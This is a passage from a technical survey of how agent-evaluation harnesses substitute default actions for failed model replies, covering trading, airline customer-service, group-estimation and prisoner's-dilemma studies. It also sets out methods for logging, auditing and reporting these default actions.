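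The original Kimi K2 made only six of the 1,280 decisions recorded for it in the main Strategic Claim games; the rest were default actions supplied by the parser. Its successor, K2.5, returned no empty replies when it played the game against itself. The first release compared the two versions and reported a change in strategy, but that comparison is void because it mostly compared K2.5's decisions with the parser's defaults.

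## Defaults in trading, customer-service and social-simulation tests

Default actions invalidated several findings in the corrected game study, but their effect is not always that large. Researchers have also measured it in tests of share trading, airline customer service and group estimation, and in another study of the prisoner's dilemma. In the trading and customer-service tests, the harness produced a striking result that had little to do with the models' choices. In the other two, researchers detected no difference, though their checks were incomplete.

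### Days without trades

In *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026), six models managed share portfolios on a broker's practice account for 18 trading days in June and July 2026. Each model worked in two harnesses. In the autonomous harness, one agent had all the tools and submitted the complete decision. In the staged harness, six agents with fixed roles, such as analyst, portfolio manager and risk officer, divided the work.

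When the autonomous harness received no valid decision, it was left with an empty portfolio instruction, so it kept the existing holdings. It recorded this as a "hold", which a cautious investor might also choose. Gemini 3.5 Flash held on 9 of the 18 days and MiniMax M3 on 8. The other four models never held, and no model held in the staged harness.

Gemini used up its tool turns on research and never submitted an allocation, even when its notes contained a complete plan for which shares to own. MiniMax submitted decisions, but with an empty value where the format required a list, so the harness rejected them.

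These holds could easily have been mistaken for a strategy. Both models traded on the first day and held on the next three, so in a four-day trial they would have seemed to buy once and then stop. From the second week on, each model traded on some days and held on others, and the two held on different days.

Before the 13th day, Qu and Chen changed the harness so that it converted the malformed values and retried failed decisions with a prompt that named the error. All 17 holds came before this change, so the harness had supplied 71 percent of the two models' 24 decisions in that period. The rates of 0.50 and 0.44 are lower because they include the six days after the change, when neither model held.

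The models had not changed, so this is good evidence that the holds were not investment decisions. It is weaker evidence about which repair worked, because Qu and Chen changed several things at once, including the feedback the models received from earlier rounds, and had no comparison group without the changes.

MiniMax also produced malformed replies in the staged harness, but it kept trading there because the harness still had a portfolio to trade when one reply was unusable. An optimiser, which is ordinary software, proposes a set of holdings. The portfolio-manager agent suggests adjustments, and further steps fit the result to the investment rules.

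The harness can therefore supply default actions even when the hold rate is zero. In year-long simulations with an older Gemini model, the harness fell back on the optimiser in about 16 percent of rounds until Qu and Chen raised the number of retries from one to three. Such a default looks like active trading, and readers probably couldn't detect it from the returns. When Qu and Chen removed the optimiser along with most other modules, the portfolio's risk-adjusted return stayed within the normal variation between runs.

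The staged harness was also worse for one model, Qwen3 235B, which kept repeating the same tool calls until its context was full. In seven attempts it never completed more than 10 of the 26 rounds, although it completed all five of its runs in the autonomous harness. The results excluded the rounds it didn't complete, which gave the least reliable entry the highest Sharpe ratio (a common measure of return relative to risk) in the table. That ratio was 9.82, from an attempt with only five remaining rounds, while the best model with reliable runs reached 3.21.

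Qu and Chen score reliability separately, but their score didn't reflect one of the two failures that led to holds. The score falls when a model leaves rounds incomplete, gives malformed replies or hits the output limit. MiniMax scored 0.49 out of 1 in the autonomous harness. Gemini scored 1.00 although the harness had supplied half its decisions, apparently because running out of tool turns didn't count as any of these failures.

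### Ungraded episodes stored as failures

A harness can also supply a default outcome, such as a failing score for an ungraded episode. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports such a default on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents on many benchmarks.

In TAU-bench Airline, one of these benchmarks, an agent has to change flight bookings for a simulated customer. The grader compares the bookings database with the correct final state, but it runs only if the conversation formally ends. That happens only when the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or the customer replies with a stop signal.

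HAL ran nine models in two harnesses. Tool-Calling was specific to this benchmark, while Generalist was meant for many. When Generalist finished, it sent the customer one closing message and exited. The customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal. Without that signal or an earlier transfer to a human, the grader never ran and HAL stored a score of zero. The grader ran on 98 percent of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51 percent of Generalist's.

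Liu replayed the agents' actions in the missing episodes and applied the benchmark's grading rule. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, Generalist's accuracy rose from 30 to 43 percent, and it tied with Tool-Calling, which it had trailed by 13 points. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
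| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The missing grades lowered some models' scores far more than others'. Within Generalist, o4-mini gained 20 points and GPT-4.1 gained 7, which moved o4-mini from just behind GPT-4.1 to well ahead of it. But each Generalist figure is based on only 40 to 82 episodes, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance.

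Most of the overall gain came from tasks in which the agent only had to look something up. These count as passed if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could pass. The same lenient rule applied to Tool-Calling, so the comparison is fair, but not all of the gain is evidence of skill. On tasks that required a change to the database, accuracy rose less, from 28 to 33 percent. Liu's regrading turned 23 failures on those tasks into passes, and in all 23 the agent had made the required change itself.

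Leaving out the ungraded episodes would have overcorrected. If the grader ran on about 51 percent of episodes in these 41 tasks too, Generalist passed about 59 percent of the graded episodes (0.30 / 0.51) and about 27 percent of the ungraded ones (0.13 / 0.49). Counting only the graded episodes would then have put Generalist far ahead of Tool-Calling, although the two were level.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks. They now describe the Generalist scores as a lower bound and say readers should not compare them directly with the Tool-Calling scores, but they have not replaced the published numbers.

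### The grader's actions in the agent's record

HAL's files also list actions the agents never took. To work out the correct final state, the grader runs the reference solution in the same simulated booking system the agent used, and the system adds those actions to the agent's list. Liu found these added actions in 68 percent of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the list showed the complete reference solution.

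The actions the grader added to the records are not default actions, because they don't replace a missing agent action and didn't affect the scores. But they mislead anyone who uses the records to study how agents behave or to train a new model. Liu replayed the listed actions for tasks whose reference solution had at least two steps. The replays gave the recorded score in 70 percent of cases, and in 92 percent after Liu removed the grader's actions.

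Cutting off the end of each list would not remove all of the grader's actions. In some Generalist episodes, the harness added its closing message after the grader had finished, which left the grader's actions in the middle of the list. Liu at first checked only the end of each list and so counted 73 graded episodes as ungraded.

### Estimates carried forward

The harness in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* reused an agent's previous answer if its new reply still failed after retries, and marked the reused answer as a fallback. In the main task, each of 50 agents estimated the time of day at which an event would peak. In every later turn, each agent saw its neighbours' latest estimates and gave a new one, with instructions to weigh its own estimate and theirs equally. Fallbacks averaged at most 3.18 percent in any condition but reached 37.87 percent in one Qwen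 trial.

To measure agreement, the study treats each estimate as an arrow pointing to a time on a 24-hour clock face. If θⱼ is the angle of agent *j*'s arrow, global agreement among *N* agents is the length of the average arrow:

*r* = |(1/*N*) Σⱼ exp(*i*θⱼ)|

Global agreement is 1 when all the agents give the same time and 0 when their estimates are evenly spread around the clock. Local agreement is the same calculation for one agent and its neighbours. The study calls a panel "synchronised" if global agreement exceeds 0.9, and "twisted" if global agreement is below 0.1 but average local agreement is above 0.7. In a twisted panel, neighbours nearly agree, but the estimates as a whole go all the way around the clock.

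The main analysis left out turns in which an agent's own estimate was a fallback. When the team added them back as a check, none of the 228 trials changed label, and the gap between the highest and lowest local agreement in a trial changed by at most 0.027.

This check shows that the labels don't depend on how the analysis counts fallbacks, but it can't show that the fallbacks had no effect on the panels, because in both versions the other agents had already seen the carried-forward estimates and responded to them. At a fallback rate of 3.18 percent, an agent with 14 neighbours would see at least one such estimate in about 36 percent of turns, if failures were independent. According to the paper, its checks don't reveal what the missing replies would have been.

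Defaults also can't easily explain one of the main results, that all 25 panels synchronised when the team rewired the network so that agents saw a different set of peers. Repeating an estimate tends to keep a panel as it is, and most panels started with estimates spread around the clock in order, so defaults would have worked against synchronisation.

Defaults could more easily have produced the twisted result. The starting estimates already had a global agreement of about 0.02 and an average local agreement above 0.85, so a panel that never replied would have met the definition of "twisted" from the start. But defaults can't be the whole explanation, because two panels that started from shuffled estimates also became twisted, and repeating old estimates could not have caused that.

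A carried-forward estimate also does little harm once a panel has settled. In a synchronised or evenly twisted panel, the average of an agent's neighbours' estimates equals its own, so an agent that followed the instructions would repeat its previous estimate anyway.

In the study's other task, agents scored short passages of writing. The 112 trials analyzed for this task contain no fallbacks, partly because the team had already excluded 27 failed or invalid trials. The team also added four replacement trials before the analysis.

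### Can a "defect" default create cooperation?

Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which they varied from 0.01 to 1,000. This should make no difference to a player who cares only about the payoffs, but it changed the cooperation rate of all six models. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates ranged from 7 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 64 for Grok 4.20.

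This study's harness entered "defect" for unreadable replies and kept a record of each decision for only one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The model played in 50 combinations of language and payoff size, with 800 decisions in each, and the records show no defaults or retries. Default actions therefore contributed nothing to its 19-point variation. For the other five models, the evidence is limited to a 2 percent limit on defaults in each collection run, and the check only flagged runs that exceeded it.

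Because the records are missing, Han and colleagues argue instead that a "defect" default can only lower a measured cooperation rate, so it can't have produced the cooperation they report. They add that if the default rate depended on payoff size, it would shrink the measured differences rather than create them.

The first claim is correct for separate decisions. With "defect" as the default, the distortion formula given earlier reduces to −*fm*, which is never positive.

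The second claim is not true in general. Uneven defaults can create a difference where none exists, as with the short and long prompts in the earlier example. They shrink a difference only when they occur mainly in the conditions where the model cooperates most. Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had two of the three smallest variations, generally cooperated less at larger payoffs. If larger payoffs also led to more unreadable replies, the defaults would have exaggerated that decline.

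In a repeated game, even the first claim can be false. *Win-stay, lose-shift* is a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result (mutual cooperation or exploiting a cooperator) and switches after a bad one. Suppose player X follows this strategy but defects in the first round, and player Y always cooperates. Each defection gives X a good result, so X defects in all ten rounds, and the overall cooperation rate is 50 percent. In the table below, Y fails to answer in round 2 and the harness enters "defect" (D*).

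| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | D | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Y | C | D* | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |

Mutual defection is a bad result, so X switches to cooperation and keeps cooperating. One defection supplied by the harness as a default has raised the cooperation rate from 50 to 85 percent.

The models in the study rarely matched this strategy exactly, but most would probably have reacted in the usual direction. In four of the five main models, agents were more likely to cooperate after their partner had cooperated. Qwen3 agents were about 10 points less likely to cooperate after their partner had cooperated than after it had defected. All five models also tended to repeat their own last move, so a default defection in the history might have made further defections more likely. The argument from direction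 therefore probably holds for these models, but it depends on how they respond to one another.

The size of the largest effects is better evidence than their direction that defaults do not explain them. In the first round, which no earlier default could have influenced, cooperation varied across payoff sizes by 76 percentage points for Grok and 31 for GPT-5.4 Nano. If 2 percent of decisions at each payoff size were defaults, they could account for at most 2 of those points.

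However, the 2 percent limit applied to each collection run as a whole. If a run covered all ten payoff sizes, its defaults could in principle all have fallen at one size and made up 20 percent of the decisions there. That would be far too few to explain Grok's result, but enough to produce a variation like Qwen3's 9.5 points.

Such a concentration seems unlikely. Han and colleagues report that one model used about 80,000 output tokens for 40,000 decisions, or two per decision. Replies that short are unlikely to reach the token limit, which caused most of Kimi K2's defaults in the corrected game study, although refusals and service errors remain possible.

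### What separated the harmless cases from the harmful ones

| Test | Share supplied by the harness | Direction of the default | Evenness | Could it affect later decisions? | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | 71% for two models before the repair | Inaction | Two of six models, in one harness | Yes | Created all 17 holds |
| Airline service | 49% of Generalist's scores, 2% of Tool-Calling's | Failure | Very uneven | No | Created a 13-point gap |
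| Clock estimates | Up to 3.18% on average, 37.87% in one trial | No change | Uneven | Yes | No label changed in the check |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | Defection | Even | No defaults occurred | None |
| Prisoner's dilemma, other five models | Limit of 2% per run | Defection | Unknown | Yes | Too small to explain the largest variations |

The two harmful cases differ from the others most clearly in their share of defaults. The harness supplied about half or more of the results in those two, and usually at most a few percent in the others. But a low share is safe by itself only when decisions don't affect one another. A default share of 5 percent lowered cooperation between the two tit-for-tat players discussed earlier by 40 points.

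The failures created false differences between agents because they affected some agents more than others. If the grader had skipped half of Tool-Calling's episodes too, both harnesses would have looked worse, but being general would not have appeared to put Generalist at a disadvantage. In the trading test, the failures affected only two models, which made inaction look like a trait of those models.

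The effect of a default depends on how it differs from what the model would have done. Repeating an agent's previous estimate was nearly harmless in a settled panel because the agent would have repeated it anyway. Defaulting to hold was harmful in the trading test because, at least in Gemini's case, the model had planned to trade.

Whether other agents respond to a default determines how much of the resulting error can be corrected afterwards. HAL's default scores caused a large error, but Liu could correct the results by grading the saved actions because the harness had assigned the scores after the agents finished. The carried-forward estimates were far fewer, but other agents had already responded to them, so regrading cannot recover the estimates those agents would otherwise have given.

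## Finding out which decisions the harness made

A default action is easiest to identify when the harness supplies it. Later, an analyst has to infer it from whatever the harness saved, and may have to rerun the test.

### Logging at run time

For each decision, the log needs at least these fields:

| Field | Contents | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | Full text of every attempt, even if empty | Whether the model gave an action |
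| Stop reason | Why generation ended, or the error code | Whether the reply was complete |
| Token count | Tokens used, and the limit in force | Whether the model ran out of tokens |
| Parser result | The action found, or NONE | Whether the parser read the reply correctly |
| Number of retries | Attempts after the first | How many extra chances the model had |
| Provenance label | Model, retry, default rule or grader | Who produced the action |
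| Recorded action | The action sent to the environment | What other players responded to |

The routine below writes all of them. If a call fails or times out, `call_model` returns empty text and puts the error code in the stop reason.

```
function decide(prompt, legal_actions):
    attempts = empty list
    action = NONE

    for n = 0 to MAX_RETRIES:
        reply  = call_model(prompt, TOKEN_LIMIT)
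        parsed = parse(reply.text)        # NONE if there is no action
        add (reply.text, reply.stop_reason,
             reply.token_count, parsed) to attempts
        if parsed is in legal_actions:
            action = parsed
            source = "model" if n = 0, otherwise "retry"
            leave the loop

    if action is NONE:
        action = default_action(legal_actions)
        source = "default rule"

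    write_log(attempts, TOKEN_LIMIT, length(attempts) - 1,
              source, action)
    return action
```

The parser never returns a default action. Only one step chooses default actions, and the same step sets the label. The routine keeps every attempt because a usable second reply would otherwise overwrite the evidence that the first one failed. A grader that adds actions to the record, as HAL's did, has to label those actions itself.

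Some harnesses need more labels because they have more than one fallback. In *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), which simulates the users of a recommender system, a fast policy makes most decisions. A language model takes over when the fast policy has no valid choice (about 0.6 percent of steps), and a random rule acts if both fail (about 0.04 percent). A single "fallback" label would not show whether the language model or the random rule chose the action.

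A default can also cover more than one action. In a side experiment in *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of 12 models playing card games for chips, models wrote programs to play for them. When a model gave two unreadable replies, the harness substituted a program that always takes the first option, as it did for four of Gemma 4 31B's 40 programs. A log of individual moves would attribute all of the substitute program's moves to Gemma unless the label for each move showed whether the model or the harness had supplied the program.

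When a program and a model both contribute to a decision, the log should keep both proposals. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) describes game-playing programs that sometimes ask a language model to choose. In its logs, the model made a valid choice for 233 of 57,179 actions, and only ten of those choices differed from the program's proposal. A reader who saw only the final actions could easily credit the model with far more of the play than it decided. The logs omit failed calls, so they can't show how often the model gave no usable answer.

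A reply may also have to pass several checks, and the log should show which one it failed so that an analyst can tell a formatting error from an illegal move. The harness in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) first extracts an action, then removes or rejects unsuitable text, such as a remark that reveals a player's secret role, and finally checks that the move is legal. If it can't parse the reply or validate the move, it uses a safe legal action and logs the failure.

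*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the instructions and settings the agent started with, and the grader's input, rubric and decision. It points out that the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider can each add instructions, so it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards exactly what input the model received.

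### Auditing an archive without labels

If an archive contains raw outputs but no provenance labels, an analyst can parse the outputs again and compare the results with the recorded actions. Pechon-Elkins and Chun built the validity mask for their 1,855 games this way. Reading the harness's code first helps, because the code shows which default each game used.

| Result of the new parse | Recorded action | Likely explanation |
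|---|---|---|
| An action | The same | The model chose it |
| An action | A different one | The harness misread or overwrote the reply |
| No action | Any | A default, or a guess by a looser parser |
| No raw output to parse | Any | Unknown |

Four quicker checks can find suspicious decisions before the analyst has a reliable parser, but the data from Pechon-Elkins and Chun show that each can miss defaults or flag genuine choices.

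Checking for empty text finds nearly all of the defaults the harness supplied for Kimi K2, but none of those it supplied for Gemini 2.5 in Text-Dixit, the game of clues and scenes. Gemini always returned some text there, but the text often broke off before the answer, and the harness replaced 62.5 percent of Gemini's moves with constants.

Token counts at the limit would point to Gemini's unfinished replies. But an unfinished reply can still contain the model's move. In a further 12.5 percent of Gemini's Text-Dixit moves, the reply was cut off but the harness still recorded the move correctly.

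A fixed default can show up as the same action repeated many times. In the bluffing game Strategic Claim, 1,104 of GPT-5-mini's decisions have the default's claim of 1 and challenge threshold of 5. In three of them, the model held a 1 and chose those values itself. This check would miss a random default, because its actions vary.

One check is to look for actions the prompt forbids. In the same game, the rules forbade the default claim of 1 unless the player held a 1. The player held a 1 about a sixth of the time, so this check would miss about a sixth of the defaults. It would also flag some real choices, because DeepSeek V3 itself made forbidden claims in 3.2 percent of its decisions.

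An analyst who can't read every log has to choose which ones to open. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests sampling runs that hit a token limit, runs that came close to a step limit, and successes with suspiciously few steps. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that more capable agents failed more often. In TAU-bench Airline, the customer-service test, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks this way. The same search could find default actions, since models that reason at length are often both more capable and more likely to run out of tokens.

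Routine data cleaning can remove the evidence. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues first filter out empty and incomplete runs. That is reasonable for a study of refusals, but if a harness stops when a model doesn't answer, the filter would hide those failures. It would also keep every run that a harness completed with default actions.

### How an audit can go wrong

The most serious mistake is to accept an action that the model only mentioned. Suppose a reply in the prisoner's dilemma reaches its token limit after "Defecting would earn 5 points now, but". A search for any form of "defect" will match this reply, although the model was probably about to argue against defecting. If the harness entered "defect" by default, the result of parsing the reply again will match the recorded action, and the decision will be wrongly counted as the model's.

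An audit that uses the harness's own parser repeats the parser's original mistakes, so comparing the two results doesn't reveal them. A random default can also match a wrongly extracted move by chance, which happens about half the time in a game with two moves.

A strict parser has the opposite problem and rejects clear answers that are in an unexpected format. It is safer to run both a strict and a lenient parser and read a sample of the replies they parse differently. If the main result is the same with both, the choice of parser matters little. The choice would have mattered for Gemini 2.5, because a stricter rule would have excluded many of the moves extracted from its unfinished replies.

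Keyword searches are no more reliable. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but reading the transcripts turned up clear refusals that contained none of these words. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking automatic labels against human ones on examples not used to develop the method. For default actions, the two figures to report are *precision*, the share of flagged decisions that were defaults, and *recall*, the share of all defaults that the audit flagged.

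The audit's own code can add defaults too. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first release incorrectly reported bluff rates of zero because a script looked for a history field that was missing from the logs of two prompt versions and treated the lack of observations as 0.0. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* avoids this by treating a period with no recorded actions as missing data.

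A label can correctly attribute a decision to the harness without showing why the harness made it. *GENSTRAT* recorded each random move its harness made for a model. Seven of the 12 models needed none, and the highest rate was 0.33 percent of moves, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But a parser bug had allowed the harness to replace a legal answer with a random move. The label "default rule" would be accurate for such a move, but only the raw output could show that the model had answered.

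### Running the harness without a model

An evaluator can replace the model with a *stub*, a few lines of code that always return an empty string. Every action then comes from the default rule, and the result is the default-only score. This needs almost no compute if the other players are fixed programs. It also tests the logging, because every decision should carry the label "default rule".

If the default in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma is "defect" and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, a stub that never answers earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. The opponent earns 9, so the stub wins, but its total is less than half the 30 points that each of two cooperating players would earn. If an evaluator ranks models by wins, a model can therefore do well by never answering. In the prisoner's dilemma games of Pechon-Elkins and Chun, the models that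 kept valid ratings never won or drew against Kimi K2, whose moves were mostly default defections.

The best published example of this check comes from an agent system, not a test harness. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds agents in which every model call must satisfy a formal rule. If five attempts all break the rule, the system uses a simple fallback program whose output provably satisfies it. The fallback is part of the product, so its answers count towards the score. The paper reports the fallback's score on its own, how often it supplied the final output, and the system's lead over the best competing method with and without the fallback cases.

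| Benchmark | Score of fallback alone | Fallback used | Lead without fallback cases, in points | Lead with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 5.1% | 5.1% | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| DafnyBench | 29.3% | 7.9% | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| τ²-bench Retail | 5.2% | 15.6% | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| τ²-bench Airline | 5.4% | 21.6% | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.0% | 2.1% | 21.3 | 21.3 |

The fallback scores poorly except on DafnyBench, where an agent adds notes to a program so that software can prove it correct. The fallback returns the program unchanged, which is enough when the program already passes. Without the default-only score, a reader might take a score of 29.3 percent on this benchmark as a sign of some skill.

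A default-only score doesn't show how much the default contributes in a run with a real model. The stub faces every task from the start, whereas in a real run the default acts only where the model has failed, often on harder tasks or partway through. Leaving out the fallback cases can also bias the score, because the remaining tasks may be easier than average. *SEVerA* is convincing mainly because it reports all these figures together and its system keeps most of its lead without the fallback.

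If the default is a random legal move, the default-only player is a random player, and it needs to be tested under the same conditions as the models. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) ran a random player in ten strategy board games, always against two language models. It used the same opponents, seats and random seeds for two stronger non-language-model players. The random player averaged 0.8 percent on the main score, compared with 10.0 percent for a player that mostly followed fixed rules. Random defaults in these games would therefore be unlikely to raise a competent model's score.

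### Changing the default

Another check is to run the same test with a different default. If decisions don't affect one another, the comparison reveals the default share even when the harness kept no labels. Let *r*_D be the recorded cooperation rate when the default is "defect" and *r*_C the rate when it is "cooperate". With default share *f* and valid-only rate *m*, the earlier formula gives

*r*_D = (1 − *f*)*m*

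*r*_C = (1 − *f*)*m* + *f*

Subtracting the first rate from the second gives *f*, and dividing *r*_D by 1 − *f* gives *m*. If the recorded rates are 72 and 92 percent, the harness made 20 percent of the decisions by default, and the model cooperated in 90 percent of the decisions it made itself.

This method needs a lot of data to detect rare defaults. If a model cooperates 90 percent of the time and 2 percent of decisions are defaults, two runs of 1,000 decisions should differ by 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance alone could easily produce the gap. When the archive has reliable labels, the analyst can substitute the other action in the file instead of doing a second run.

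In a repeated game, the gap no longer equals the default share, because the other player responds to the default actions. In the earlier game between two tit-for-tat players, the gap would be 40 points for a default share of 5 percent. The test still shows how much the result depends on the researcher's choice of default, but it can't show which result is closer to what the model would have done.

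### Raising the completion limit

If many replies stop at the token limit, the evaluator can raise the limit and rerun the failed decisions, as O'Hare did. This can recover most of the missing answers, but not from a model that refuses or is stuck in a loop.

Whether the new results should replace the old ones depends on the purpose of the test. Kirgis and colleagues note that a tight token budget is a flaw in a test of general ability, but is part of what a test of a particular combination of model, harness and budget measures. In a repeated game, the evaluator also has to replay everything after the first recovered answer, because the other player may respond differently to it.

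Changing a setting can affect more than the number of defaults. Banerjee and colleagues compared two versions of their retry procedure on HumanEvalDafny. When the procedure showed the model which part of the rule its last attempt had broken, fallback use fell from 9.1 to 5.1 percent and the score rose from 88.8 to 97.0 percent. Replacing those 4 percent of fallback answers could add at most 4 points, so at least half of the 8.2-point improvement came from better answers on other tasks.

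*GENSTRAT* shows how reruns can correct archived results. After finding the parser bug and a separate error in how one session displayed the rules, the team replayed 45 affected matches with the same random seeds and excluded another 21 that the display error had altered. The team couldn't replay another 58, about 0.14 percent of the total, and kept them as played. Leaving those 58 out would change no model's rating by more than about 0.01 chips per game.

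### Crossing models with harnesses

Running several models in several harnesses can show whether a failure depends on the model, the harness or a particular combination of the two. Zhang and colleagues combined four models with four harnesses on up to six benchmarks. They analysed 52,168 runs, including some with two additional reference systems and some under harder test conditions.

Besides task scores, they measured the *Valid Completion Rate* (VCR), the share of runs that end normally and leave something the grader can assess, whether right or wrong. For *T* tasks with *R* runs each, it is

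VCR = (1/*TR*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *N*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢⱼ

where *N*ᵢⱼ is 1 if run *j* of task *i* ended normally and *V*ᵢⱼ is 1 if it left a result the grader could use. Otherwise, each is 0.

The ranking of models depended on the harness. On 45 hard software-repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 36 percent to 31 percent in the Codex CLI harness but lost 32 percent to 63 percent in OpenCode. DeepSeek's average VCR on the four benchmarks it could run stayed between 91 and 94 percent in all four harnesses, although its task scores varied more.

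A combination can also do better or worse than its two parts would suggest. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the residual

Δ = *v*ₘₕ − *v*ₘ − *v*ₕ + *v*

where *v*ₘₕ is the VCR of a model in a harness, *v*ₘ is the model's average, *v*ₕ is the harness's average and *v* is the overall average. Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI was 17.6 points below expectation on software repair and 14.4 points above it on a test of long-context planning. A single label such as "unreliable model" or "bad harness" would fit neither result.

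A model can have a high VCR without doing the work. The table shows Kimi K2.7's results on ClawMark, a test of office tasks that last several simulated days. The last column gives the number of runs in which the model stated in its reasoning that it intended to act, but its reply contained no tool call or visible text.

| Harness | Average score | VCR | Runs with an intention but no action |
|---|---|---|---|
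| OpenCode | 70.4 | 88.0% | 0% |
| DeepAgents | 58.7 | 53.3% | 0% |
| Codex CLI | 12.0 | 100% | 6.8% |
| Pi CLI | 11.9 | 99.3% | 40.5% |

The two harnesses with nearly perfect VCRs had by far the lowest scores. The missing actions alone don't explain this, because within both Codex CLI and Pi CLI, the runs that had them scored less than 1.3 points below the same harness's other runs.

VCR can't detect default actions either. If the harness supplied every move in a prisoner's dilemma, the game would still end normally with a valid score, and its VCR would be 100 percent. Crossed comparisons change prompts, tools and memory along with error handling, so they can't isolate the effect of a default rule. To do that, an evaluator would have to run each model in versions of one harness that differ only in that rule.

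### When only the final tables survive

A table of final actions gives only a loose limit on the number of defaults. If a harness enters "defect" for missing answers and the recorded cooperation rate is 70 percent, none, some or all of the other 30 percent could be defaults. The model's own cooperation rate could be anywhere from 70 to 100 percent. The table can rule out defaults only if the default action never appears in it. If the harness's code is also gone, a reader may not know which action to look for.

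Running the model again can help estimate how often it fails, but it can't show which of the old decisions were defaults, what caused them or when the first one occurred in each game. The model may also no longer be available, as with GPT-4o-mini. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want developers to release logs with their benchmark results and, where necessary, to remove private material or give access only to independent evaluators.

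Researchers can't recover an answer the model never gave, even from complete logs, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to retract their claims about Kimi K2 instead of correcting them.

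## Analysing and reporting results that contain default actions

An analyst who knows which actions the harness supplied can treat them in several ways, which may give different results. The right choice depends on whether the study is about the model alone or the model and harness together.

### What each analysis measures

Medical researchers face a similar choice when patients in a trial don't take their assigned drug. Suppose 100 patients are assigned a drug, and 20 stop taking it because it makes them sick. An *intention-to-treat* analysis includes all 100 and estimates the effect of prescribing the drug. A *per-protocol* analysis includes only the 80 who took it as directed. It comes closer to measuring the effect of taking the drug, but it can mislead because those 80 may have been healthier from the start.

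An as-recorded rate resembles an intention-to-treat result because it covers every decision the harness put to the model. A valid-only rate resembles a per-protocol result and can be biased in the same way, because the decisions a model answers may differ from those it doesn't answer.

The analogy with drug trials is imperfect because a trial can still measure the health of patients who stopped taking the drug, while a harness that enters "defect" has measured nothing. A rate that includes default actions is therefore useful mainly when the same default rule will operate in real use. For example, if a company's trading agent keeps its holdings whenever the model fails to answer, its customers' returns include the days when this happens. But nobody plans to deploy a harness that defects on a model's behalf in the prisoner's dilemma, so a cooperation rate that includes those defections describes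 a combination of model and harness that exists only in the experiment.

| Treatment of default actions | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as choices | How did the model and harness perform together? | The result depends on the default rule |
| Drop the decision | What did the model do when it answered? | Other players' reactions to the default stay in the data |
| Drop the episode | What did the model do in episodes where it always answered? | Those episodes may be easier |
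| Rerun the episode | What does the model do on another attempt, or with the fault fixed? | Selective reruns can favour one result |
| Report bounds | What could the rate have been if the model had always answered? | The range may be too wide to be useful |

A study can report results both with and without default actions. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which tests how models combine evidence into a probability, keeps every decision in its main estimates. If a reply is empty, truncated, refused or unreadable, the harness records the prior, meaning the probability before any evidence, and flags the entry. As a check, the study repeats its main analysis on the 2,969 cases in which all the relevant answers were valid.

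Even this default isn't neutral, because it resembles the answer of a model that ignored the evidence, and such a model can score better than one that misread the evidence. Failures were too rare for this to matter much. One model, Luna, failed on 0.06 percent of its answers in the main test.

### Dropping whole episodes

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. If the parser found none of the permitted option labels in a reply, Affonso excluded the whole trial (one complete game) rather than substituting an action. The failure rate was below 1 percent for every model and game.

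In a repeated game, dropping the whole episode has an advantage over dropping only the default decision, because it also removes any retaliation that a default defection provoked. Separate episodes don't affect one another, so an analyst can calculate the largest possible error even when the players respond to each other. If 1 percent of a model's episodes are missing, its average cooperation rate per episode can be wrong by at most 1 percentage point. Cooperation in Affonso's study ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and excluding about 1 percent of episodes could not explain that difference.

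It matters whether "below 1 percent" refers to replies or to games. A ten-round game between two models requires 20 replies, and a single unreadable reply excludes the game. If each reply had an independent 0.6 percent chance of being unreadable, about 11 percent of these games would be excluded. The larger part of Affonso's study, with 16 models, was meant to produce 54,560 trials, but the published table lists 47,969 for those models, about 12 percent fewer. Other causes, such as interrupted runs, could explain the shortfall, and a count of excluded trials would show how much of it came from exclusions.

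Excluding games with unreadable replies also affects models that always answer. Each exclusion removes the game from both players' records, so the results of a model that always answers come disproportionately from games against reliable opponents.

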